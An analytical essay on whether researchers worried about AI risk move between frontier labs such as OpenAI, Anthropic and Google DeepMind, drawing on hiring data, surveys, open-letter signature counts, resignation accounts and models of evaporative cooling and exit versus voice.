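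Shares can also produce high retention without loyalty. Suppose two people join different labs, each with a $1 million grant of shares that gradually becomes theirs over four years. After two years, each is still due half the grant, originally worth $500,000. If one lab's value has doubled, leaving it costs that person $1 million, and if the other's has risen tenfold, leaving costs $5 million. The second lab will probably keep more people, including some who have come to dislike it. Fast growth attracts newcomers for the same reason. Axios reports that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock market listing, and that Amodei was worried about people coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. If he was right, then as Anthropic became richer, joining it became weaker evidence that a person fears AI.

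Some researchers also thought they should make as much money as they could soon, because AI might take over much of their work and weaken their bargaining power. A strong belief in fast progress could therefore lead someone to join the lab that pays the most, even though that belief often goes with a high estimate of the risk.

Researchers told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. These motives are hard to separate from views on risk. A safety researcher who joins Anthropic because it gives their project more computing power is choosing based on research conditions, but Anthropic may fund the project because its leaders are worried about risk.

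The ratio of people moving to Anthropic to people moving the other way was higher for DeepMind (11) than for OpenAI (8), which counts mildly against risk as the main reason for the moves. If people were mostly leaving because of carelessness, the flow should be most one-sided from the lab that looks most careless, and it was OpenAI that had the public quarrels over safety in those years. But DeepMind's staff may have had other grievances, such as the slowness of a very large parent company, and without the number of moves, the difference between the ratios could easily be noise.

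Better data could separate some of these explanations. If shares and momentum drive the moves, salespeople and engineers should both go to whichever lab is growing fastest, and switch direction when another lab takes the lead. If views on risk drive them, safety staff should move more consistently in one direction than other engineers with similar offers, even when the cautious lab is doing badly. SignalFire's figures don't separate safety staff from other employees.

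### What surveys have asked

The best-known series of surveys of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. The 2024 results came out in 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

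Most of these people were academics who didn't work for any AI company. Alexander uses them to answer the charge that labs talk about extinction to advertise their products, and academics are the right people to ask for that purpose. He also argues that people at the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or never worked at one. The survey can't establish that, because nobody asked a representative group of lab staff the same question. His other evidence is the views of famous individuals, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are famous partly because they are worried.

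If Alexander is right, that would count against one version of the sorting hypothesis, in which the field's worried people have collected inside the labs or been driven out of them. Worried staff could still be gathering at one lab and unworried staff at another, with the average across labs in the middle.

A common objection to surveys like this is that worried people are more likely to respond. The researchers checked for this in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This is some evidence against bias linked to traits that can be looked up, such as where people work or how often they are cited. It can't rule out that, among people with similar traits, the more worried ones were more likely to respond.

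The same paper shows how quickly opinions can change. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but a year later that date had moved up to 2047. So it would be a mistake to compare a 2024 survey at one lab with a 2026 survey at another, since the difference might only reflect two years of new models.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that over half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel made in May and June 2026. The experts' median estimate was a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at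 predicting events, put the chance at 70%. An event could meet that threshold and still fall far short of extinction, so a high estimate here needn't mean a high estimate of extinction risk.

The nearest thing to a public survey of a lab's own staff comes from Anthropic, though it isn't about danger. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic employees with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, and 5% of American workers thought the same about their own work.

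Those are very large gaps, and expecting powerful AI soon is part of what makes people worry about it. But an enthusiast who thinks AI will cure every disease by 2030 would give the same answers as someone who thinks it will kill us by then. The results also don't show that Anthropic differs from other labs. OpenAI's staff might answer the same way, since they also work with unreleased models every day. The gap with the public could come from who joins Anthropic or from what people learn there.

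No public survey seems to have measured risk views lab by lab. The labs may have such data themselves. Shah recalled that Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers about risk, but one company's internal survey doesn't show how its researchers compare with those at other labs, even when the results become public.

### Counting signatures

Without a survey, the closest substitute is to see which employees sign public statements about AI risk. Lab employees have signed several since 2024.

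In September 2024 a group of current and former lab employees publicly supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against severe harm and would have protected whistleblowers. The signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. The governor vetoed the bill later that month. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counts about 120 signatures, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113. Of those 113, 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

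These 37 names are the most informative on the list because of the positions their companies took. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came round after changes to the text, according to Alexander's *SB 1047 our side of the story*. An OpenAI employee who signed was publicly contradicting the company, which had only recently backed away from agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised it. Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, took no such risk by signing. The 15 people who signed from OpenAI therefore probably cared a good deal about the subject, and an unknown number of others agreed with them but kept quiet. The counts are too small to rank the labs.

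*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was much bigger. Its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that AI may soon do AI research itself, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any single company or country from slowing down alone. The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now.

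The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The count had risen to 1,324 in the version Willison describes. The table below compares the first day's figures with those for the 2024 letter and a third statement, from October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely and with public support. The figures for the October 2025 statement come from the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

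| Current staff who signed | SB 1047 letter, 2024 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, first day, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no separate count | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 4 | 330 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 19 | 5 | 191 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | 62 |

Only the 2026 numbers are large enough to express as shares of staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures that evening by the number of people listing each employer on LinkedIn. The shares were 9.8% at Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google (199 of 10,219).

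On these figures, an Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee and five times as likely as a Google one. The staff counts are uncertain, though. Another figure for OpenAI's staff in 2026 is only 4,500, which would raise its share to 7.8%, not far below Anthropic's. DeepMind's true share is probably lower than 1.9%, because the 10,219 people appear to be DeepMind's staff, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business. Meta's share can't be worked out, because nobody knows how many of its tens of thousands of employees count as AI staff.

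A share of all staff is also different from a share of researchers. Anthropic's list includes recruiters and account executives as well as the people who train models. The views of recruiters and account executives affect a company's mood, but these employees don't decide what goes into the next model.

### What a signature means

Even perfect counts would not show what people meant by signing. The wording of *Pacing the Frontier* was mild enough for people with very different views to sign it. They included Coxon, who quit over the danger two months later; Hubinger, who sees a large risk; and Shah, who expects things will probably go all right. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers don't agree with one another. At OpenAI, Micah Carroll wrote that an "indefinite ban" might soon be needed, while another signer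 opposed stopping at all.

thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, since it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. That makes the letter better politics and a worse survey. It could also miss people at the worried end. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, complained that the text played down the threat. An employee who felt the same way might have refused to sign, and would then look just like a colleague who thinks the whole subject is nonsense.

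Each lab's position probably had a large effect on how many of its staff signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees needed little courage to sign a letter their bosses had signed, and in some teams it may have been harder not to sign.

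The table above hints at this effect. In 2024 and 2025, slightly more people signed at DeepMind than at OpenAI. In 2026, when OpenAI backed the letter, its signers outnumbered Google's by 330 to 191. OpenAI also grew in those years and the earlier counts are tiny, so the change may have other causes. But even at Anthropic, only six people signed the call for a ban in 2025, none of them from the leadership, while 533 signed the milder, company-approved letter nine months later. New models had come out in between and the risk was more in the news, but the number of worried people at Anthropic is unlikely to have grown almost ninetyfold.

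Differences in how willing staff are to sign could explain the whole gap between the labs. Suppose a fifth of the staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI agree with the letter. If half of those who agree sign at Anthropic, where the chief executive also signed, and a sixth sign at OpenAI, then 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's would have signed, which is almost exactly what Trask found.

The number of signatures also depends on who collects them. thezvi noticed that the organisers seemed to focus on senior and well-known people. Letters like this spread through friends and colleagues, so a lab where the organisers know many people will have more signatures. Once half a team has signed, the others may sign to avoid explaining why they haven't. xAI was conspicuously missing from the letter, but outsiders can't tell whether its staff were unworried, were afraid of the company, or had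 never been asked.

The share of signers who stayed anonymous is a poor measure of how afraid people are of their own lab. Signing anonymously should reduce fear of the employer, and 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list did so. By a hand count, they made up about a third of the signers at Google, a quarter at Anthropic and a little under a fifth at OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had endorsed the letter, so if people hid their names mainly from their employers, it should have had a much smaller share of anonymous signers than Meta, but it had a larger one. Some people may have been worried about strangers on the internet, visa trouble or future employers.

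The letters make it more likely than not that Anthropic has a larger share of worried staff than its rivals. OpenAI also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and some of its senior people signed, but a smaller share of its staff signed than at Anthropic, even using the lower headcount. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, and the letters can't show whether sorting, hiring or changed minds produced the difference.

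### The survey nobody has run

An anonymous survey asking the same questions at every lab in the same week would answer much of this. An outside body would have to run it, since few people will tell their employer they think it is reckless. Respondents should estimate the chance of a clearly defined catastrophe by a fixed date. Separate questions should cover whether they trust their lab and whether they think their own work there does any good, because a single question about "concern" would mix the three together.

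A survey could detect a difference between labs with a few hundred respondents at each. Suppose 400 employees answer at each of two labs, and 40% are worried about AI risk at one and 30% at the other. The standard error of that gap, roughly the difference that chance alone tends to produce, is about 3.4 percentage points. A 10-point gap would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, provided that worried people at both labs were equally likely to answer.

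Finding out why the labs differ is harder, because it requires surveying the same people over time. New staff could answer in their first week and again a year later. If newcomers at two labs differ in the first week, then researchers are sorting themselves between the labs or the employers are selecting them. If they start out alike but differ a year later, their colleagues or their work probably changed their minds. Comparing the people who quit with those who stay would show whether a lab is losing its worried staff faster than the rest.

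But moves between labs are rare. With the quit rates in the 6 to 1 example, only one in a hundred people at lab A goes to lab B in a year, so a survey of 400 people at lab A would include about four who make that move. Researchers would need to follow thousands of respondents for several years and link each person's answers to their later jobs. Linking them is awkward when the survey promises anonymity and only a handful of people made a particular move. An outside body could keep the list matching names to answers and publish only totals.

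An easier test, which needs no help from the labs, would follow the 867 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day. A researcher could match each signer with a colleague in a similar job who didn't sign, and check in two years where everyone works. If signers at OpenAI and Google had moved to Anthropic much more often than their matches, and signers at Anthropic had stayed more often than theirs, that would be better evidence of sorting than any ratio of job moves. The test would still depend on how well signing reflects a person's view of risk.

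Researchers running either study should also ask the people who moved which other job offers they had and what those paid, to find out who gave up money to work at a lab they considered safer.

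## Why people say they joined and left, 2020 to 2026

Some of the people who changed jobs have explained why in resignation letters, posts and interviews. These accounts describe motives, which can't be learned from counting job moves, but they are hard to check, and people have good reasons to leave things out when describing their own resignations. What each person gave up helps show how far to trust their account, since someone who gave up a lot of money over a principle is easier to believe than someone who joined a rival for a raise.

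### How Anthropic began

Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Fortune attributes the split to their worry that OpenAI cared more about selling the technology than about safety. Amodei denied part of this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that commercialisation wasn't the reason for the split, and that he had himself worked on commercialising GPT-3, an early language model. He said they disagreed about how to commercialise the technology.

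By 2026 Dario Amodei was talking more about trust. He told Bloomberg that he saw no point in arguing with someone he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*.

Altman has a different explanation for why safety people keep leaving OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" don't match much of traditional AI safety.

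Amodei and Altman agree that they wanted different things, but each gives an account that suits him. In Amodei's version, Anthropic exists as a matter of principle, while Altman presents a dispute about decisions as a clash of personalities. Amodei was also speaking more than five years after the split, when the two companies were competing for the same customers and preparing to go public.

The founders can't have objected to building powerful AI as such, because they went straight on to build it. Their departure is evidence that they distrusted OpenAI's leaders and thought they could do more good elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that they saw a larger risk than the people who stayed. They gave up good jobs at a leading lab for a start-up with no product. Their shares have since made them very rich, but they couldn't have counted on that in 2020.

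### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

Fortune (2025) quotes Leike's complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for a long time before reaching a breaking point. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. His move is about as close as any public case comes to sorting between labs, because the work stayed much the same and the complaint was about caution. But his complaint was about how OpenAI used its time and money, so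 a colleague who saw the same danger but trusted Altman more might have stayed.

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, made the same move three months later. His account of OpenAI was nearly the opposite of Leike's, a difference that a count of job moves would miss. He wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he wrote that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He may have wanted to be polite to old friends, or his projects may have gone better than Leike's. By February 2025 he was leaving Anthropic too, for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer (Fortune, 2025).

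Sutskever's reasons for leaving OpenAI are less clear. When he resigned, he wrote that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) safely. A month later he started a rival, Safe Superintelligence, which planned to make a safe superintelligence its first product. He hasn't criticised OpenAI's safety work in public, although he reportedly helped bring about the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. His resignation message can't have given all his reasons, but the others are guesswork. His new company lost its chief executive in 2025, according to Axios.

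Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and forecasting AI progress. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity at 70%, according to the New York Post (2024), and said he quit in April 2024 because he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". He had tried to change the company first. In Huxiu's retelling of the *New York Magazine* interviews, he recalls that leaders listened very well to everybody's concerns and agreed with them, but then did nothing.

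Kokotajlo's testimony deserves extra weight because he risked losing his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He kept the shares in the end, and went on to found a small non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI.

Kokotajlo could have tried Anthropic, where he had known people since the company began. But he kept hearing people at the labs argue that they should first gain power and a good reputation, and later use them to do good, for example by pushing for sensible regulation. He calls this a moral debt. The company takes risks now and promises to make up for them later, but it can keep putting that off as long as a rival is still moving. For someone who thinks this way, moving to a more cautious lab doesn't solve much, because that lab is making the same promise.

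The most quoted figure about these departures also comes from Kokotajlo, and it is one former employee's estimate. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* adds that he didn't give specific reasons for every departure but believed they matched his own view.

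In *OpenAI*, thezvi lists seven safety researchers known to have left the company in about six months: Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders and Ryan Lowe. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

### Two resignations in one week

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI within a few days of each other. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week. CNN (2026) described a wave of researchers "loudly ringing the alarm bell on the way out", though Sharma and Hitzig were warning about different things.

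Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" and mentioning biological weapons and other crises as well as AI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he never said exactly why he was leaving. He came closest when he remarked on how hard it had been, throughout his time there, to let values govern actions. This could be a criticism of Anthropic, of himself, or of people in general. He said he would move back to Britain, write, and study poetry.

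Hitzig gave much more specific reasons in an essay for the *New York Times*. She objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and warned that the chatbot could manipulate its users in ways nobody yet understands. The headline, quoted in 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, compared OpenAI's mistakes to Facebook's. Her objections don't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

At the time, Anthropic was running commercials that attacked OpenAI for putting advertisements in its chatbot. A researcher who hated advertising might well have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that month, and anyone counting job moves would have recorded this as a choice of the cautious lab.

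### Jacob Coxon

Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2026 and considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). If he moved for that reason, the move was sorting in the strict sense. In early September he resigned from Anthropic too and said he was leaving the industry.

A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the plan for the coming year convinced him to quit, by his account in Huxiu. He already feared that the next models might come up with research ideas as good as a human researcher's and need very little supervision. He had always assumed that the whole of society would start to treat superintelligence as a serious problem when it got close. But some of the people in the conversation, who were building these models, no longer expected governments to regulate in time, and had even less hope of international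 cooperation. He didn't want to take part. Once he had quit, he would probably tell everyone, but he had no idea what he would do after that.

Coxon's reasons included a belief about whether the rest of the world will act in time, which has little to do with any particular lab. A person can work happily at a company that is racing its competitors while expecting outsiders to step in and impose rules. If they stop expecting that, the same job looks much worse, even though the company hasn't changed its behavior.

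Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that staff have to stay six to get any shares. The shares he gave up would probably have been worth a great deal, since Anthropic is preparing for a stock market listing at a value that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up the company. He still owns shares in OpenAI and so might gain when Anthropic looks bad, but he accused OpenAI in the same post.

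Coxon told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China was helping people at the company justify pushing ahead. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon had revealed no private information and no specific wrongdoing. That is a fair reason not to treat the post as evidence of misconduct, but it matters less for understanding why he left, since people can resign over a plan before anyone carries it out.

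Jeff Wu, another of the eight people *New York Magazine* interviewed, partly supports Coxon's description of Anthropic. Wu spent six years at OpenAI, some of them on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. He says OpenAI focuses on the benefits of AI, which gives it a reason to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic, in his account, focuses on the risks but needs to believe that its competitors are bad people, because otherwise it would have no reason to race them. He describes both companies as ending up building more powerful models. Wu and Coxon are only two people, and both are former employees, but each has worked at both labs.

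### What the people who stayed said

Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth prominent exit or mass statement over safety at the frontier labs since 2023. It differed from the others in how his colleagues reacted. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, but added that the risk from current models was low (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

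Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks was speaking for himself, and nobody has published figures that confirm the second remark. If he is right, the most worried people are staying, and they are often the ones with the most influence and shares.

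Hubinger and Coxon seem to have seen roughly the same danger at the same company but made opposite choices. Part of the explanation may be their jobs. Coxon's work made models more powerful, so by his own reasoning doing it well added to the danger, while Hubinger's work is meant to reduce it. Coxon could have asked for a transfer, and he told *New York Magazine* that Anthropic's staff will readily take duller and lower-status jobs if the mission seems to need it. But a transfer wouldn't have changed the company's plan, which was what he objected to.

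Researchers also have less obvious reasons to stay. Coxon said that working at a lab is one way to cope with helplessness, because watching the next model being trained feels a little safer than reading about it. A researcher once warned Kokotajlo that he would be nobody after leaving, and asked who would protect him. One of the interviews compares leaving a lab to giving up a nationality. However risky they think AI is, people who leave lose their salary, shares, colleagues, access to computing power and knowledge of what is coming.

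### Is a cautious lab the last stop?

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Wu and Schulman moved there from OpenAI and later left, and Sharma left without joining another lab. These departures are some evidence against the idea that worried researchers keep moving until they reach a lab careful enough for them. If they did, most should stay at Anthropic, given its reputation for caution.

These four cases show that people sometimes leave cautious labs, but not that they usually do. Anthropic kept a larger share of its recent hires than any other lab SignalFire measured. People who are very worried about AI also keep joining. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, joined in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the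 team he had led at that funder, which studied whether AI would be, in the team's shorthand, "soon", "fast", "big" and "bad".

Coxon's path fits the model of pay, harm and impact. In that model, a researcher whose estimate of the danger keeps rising goes first to the cautious lab and then leaves the labs altogether, but a loss of trust can also push someone out. Coxon says that his estimate of the danger rose and that he lost trust, both within a few months, so we can't tell from his case which mattered more.

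A lab's reputation for caution may even make this sort of disappointment more likely. A lab that recruits people by promising to take the danger seriously will employ more people who notice when it seems not to. Coxon had gone to Anthropic because he thought it was better, so he had more to be disappointed by than someone who joins a company without high expectations. According to Nolan, most of the earlier public criticism from departing employees had been aimed at OpenAI.

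### Leaving for other reasons

Many researchers have moved to OpenAI, or left a lab for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In January 2026 several key employees left Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, and returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes the episode as part of a cut-throat struggle for talent. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), one of those who returned, Barret Zoph, had left the start-up over "alleged misconduct" and was leaving OpenAI for a second time by June.

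The same article covers Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI and Jumper's from Google to Anthropic, which they announced within two days of each other. Shazeer left although Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in him and part of his start-up's team. Axios reports nothing about danger in either announcement, and Jumper's move to Anthropic alone doesn't show that he chose it for safety reasons.

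Other people had specific objections. Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI in August 2024 after almost four years, objected to its use of copyrighted material (Fortune, 2024). Miles Brundage, who led policy research there, left two months later, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He later founded AVERI, an organisation that wants outsiders to audit AI companies, on the grounds that companies shouldn't assess themselves. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, argued after quitting that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

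Two of the motives in the *New York Magazine* interviews, concern about jobs and concern about military work, are easy to mistake for fear of extinction. Pamela Mishkin, who ran OpenAI's economic research, worried about what AI would do to people's jobs. She thought the safety debate had split between present harms, such as bias, and the distant end of humanity, and had skipped the painful economic change in between. Military work has also caused friction among people who stayed. When OpenAI employees raised concerns about its contracts with the Pentagon, Altman told them they might have opinions about particular American strikes, but "you don't get to weigh in on that".

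The table sorts the main cases by where people went.

| Who | Left | Destination | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and co-founders, 2020–21 | OpenAI | A new company, Anthropic | Different vision, lack of trust |
| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | OpenAI | Advocacy and forecasting | No hope that OpenAI would act responsibly |
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | Another lab, Anthropic | Products came before safety |
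| Sutskever, May 2024 | OpenAI | A new company, Safe Superintelligence | No criticism of OpenAI |
| Schulman, August 2024 | OpenAI | Another lab, Anthropic, then a start-up | Hands-on alignment work |
| Brundage, October 2024 | OpenAI | An outside auditor, AVERI | Freedom to publish |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | Out of the field | Unclear |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | OpenAI | Advocacy, with a newspaper essay | Advertising and manipulation |
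| Coxon, May 2026 | OpenAI | Another lab, Anthropic | Anthropic seemed more cautious |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | Out of the industry | A reckless race to superintelligence |

Of the people in these ten well-known cases, only Leike and Coxon went from one existing lab to another and tied the move to caution. Coxon did so in May 2026, before becoming less hopeful. The others who complained about safety started a company, became critics or gave up on the labs. Ten cases can't establish how common each route is, but they give little support to the idea that worried researchers steadily move from careless labs to careful ones.

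### Who explains themselves in public

People who publish their reasons are a small and unrepresentative group. Suppose 600 people leave a lab over a few years, 30 because they worry about the danger of AI and 570 for other reasons. A third of the worried group publish their reasons, because they left to warn people, but only one in a hundred of the others do. That produces 10 public explanations about danger and about 6 about something else. Danger would then account for more than 60% of the explanations but only 5% of the departures.

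Some worried leavers may also stay silent, because exit agreements, company shares and hopes of another job in a small industry all discourage criticism. If only one of the 30 worried leavers in the example wrote publicly about danger, a reader might take that person for a lone eccentric, even though 29 others had quietly left for the same reason. Public letters therefore tend to exaggerate the proportion of people who leave over risk and understate their number.

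Stated reasons can also flatter the speaker. Concern for humanity sounds like a better reason to leave than a dispute with a manager, and few people say they moved for money, though labs pay very large sums to attract staff. Praise for a former employer is just as suspect, as Sutskever's farewell suggests. People who join a lab are careful about what they say too. Carlsmith openly says that he showed his post to communications staff at both his former employer and Anthropic before publishing it.

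Journalists then choose among the people willing to talk. *New York Magazine* picked eight people who had left AI labs for an article about what to do if your employer might destroy the world, so it was unlikely to choose people who had left for reasons unrelated to risk.

Off-the-record interviews with people who are still at the labs avoid some of these problems. Qureshi describes a series of them with researchers who admitted the risks and went on building. Some were sincerely optimistic, some thought the technology was coming whatever they did, and some feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" if they didn't get rich first. Others believed they were creating a worthy successor to humanity, so they could think AI was very likely to replace us and still see no reason to resign.

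## What departures do to opinion and dissent inside a lab

When a researcher who is more worried about risk than most of their colleagues quits, the lab's average level of worry falls slightly, even though no one who stays has changed their mind. If many worried people quit, those who stay may also stop objecting. The size of these effects depends on who leaves, where they go and who replaces them.

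### Evaporative cooling

Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named this effect in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). He took the term from physics, where researchers cool a trapped gas by letting its fastest atoms escape. Those atoms carry away more energy than average, so the remaining gas gets colder. Yudkowsky thought something similar could explain why some cults become more fanatical after an embarrassment such as a failed prophecy. The doubters leave first, and can then no longer restrain the believers who stay.

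Employees who are worried about AI may be the first to leave an AI lab. In a hypothetical example, lab X has nine employees who rate their concern about AI from 1 to 9, one at each score. Lab Y has three employees, at 8, 9 and 10. X's employees at 7, 8 and 9 then move to Y.

| | Lab X | Lab Y | All twelve people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 to 9, average 5 | 8, 9, 10, average 9 | Average 6 |
| After | 1 to 6, average 3.5 | 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, average 8.5 | Average 6 |

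Both labs become less concerned on average, although nobody's opinion has changed. The movers' average of 8 was above the average at X and below the average at Y. If Y's three employees had started at 5, 6 and 7, the same arrivals would have raised its average from 6 to 7. So a cautious lab that hires worried people from a rival becomes more cautious only if the new hires are more worried on average than its existing staff.

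If the three people had left the industry instead, X would still have fallen to 3.5 and Y would have stayed at 9. The average among people working at the labs would have dropped from 6 to 5.3, with nine people remaining. Most of the well-known researchers who left over safety came closer to leaving the industry than to moving between labs.

Dissent can fall much further than average concern. Suppose the person at X with a score of 9 would object to a risky launch unprompted, and everyone else there with a score of 5 or more would object only after someone more worried had spoken up. Before the moves, five people object. Afterwards, the people at 5 and 6 are as worried as they were, but nobody objects because the person who would have gone first now works elsewhere. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* has a similar idea about internet forums, where an articulate extremist makes milder disagreement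 look normal, though Yudkowsky tells readers to be skeptical of it.

A few departures hardly change the average level of concern about risk in a large lab. If 4,500 employees have an average concern score of 5 and 20 people who score 9 leave, the average falls to 4.98. But if only 40 of the 4,500 were willing to object openly, and those 20 were among them, the lab has lost half its objectors, which a survey of the whole staff would not show.

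The evidence that real groups behave this way is weaker than the arithmetic. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the 1950s flying-saucer cult described in the book *When Prophecy Fails*. Kelly (2025) found from newly unsealed archives that the book's central claims were false. The group had been seeking converts well before the prophecy failed, and it quickly gave up its beliefs afterwards, so there was no growing fanaticism to explain. Yudkowsky also remembers a mailing list where a few members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit or stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. That is closer to what might happen at a lab, but it is one person's recollection.

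### When leaving weakens objections, and when it strengthens them

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) studied the choice between leaving an organisation (exit) and trying to change it from within (voice). In the book's best-known example, a state school gets worse, and the parents who care most about education, who would also have been the best at complaining, move their children to private schools. The school is funded by taxes, so losing them barely affects it, and the parents who remain are less likely to say exactly what went wrong. Hirschman writes that in such cases exit changes nothing and voice is "fatally weakened".

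This can happen at a lab only if the people who care most about safety leave first, the lab manages well enough without them, and their replacements care less about safety. Executives who are tired of hearing about safety might even welcome a critic's resignation. Latin American rulers similarly long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, which reduced the criticism they faced at home.

But the possibility of leaving can also make leaders listen. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a loss that leaders can prevent by changing their policy. Voice has drawbacks too, but it gives members a share of what everyone gains when nobody has to leave.

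Suppose a researcher objects to an early launch. Losing the researcher would cost the lab $10 million and delaying the launch would cost it $4 million, so the lab has a reason to delay, but only if it believes the researcher would otherwise quit. If the researcher minds the launch as much as losing $3 million, and would forfeit $1 million in shares by quitting, the threat is believable. If the shares are worth $5 million, the researcher will stay either way, and the lab can launch. The generous share grants that help labs keep people also make their threats to leave less convincing.

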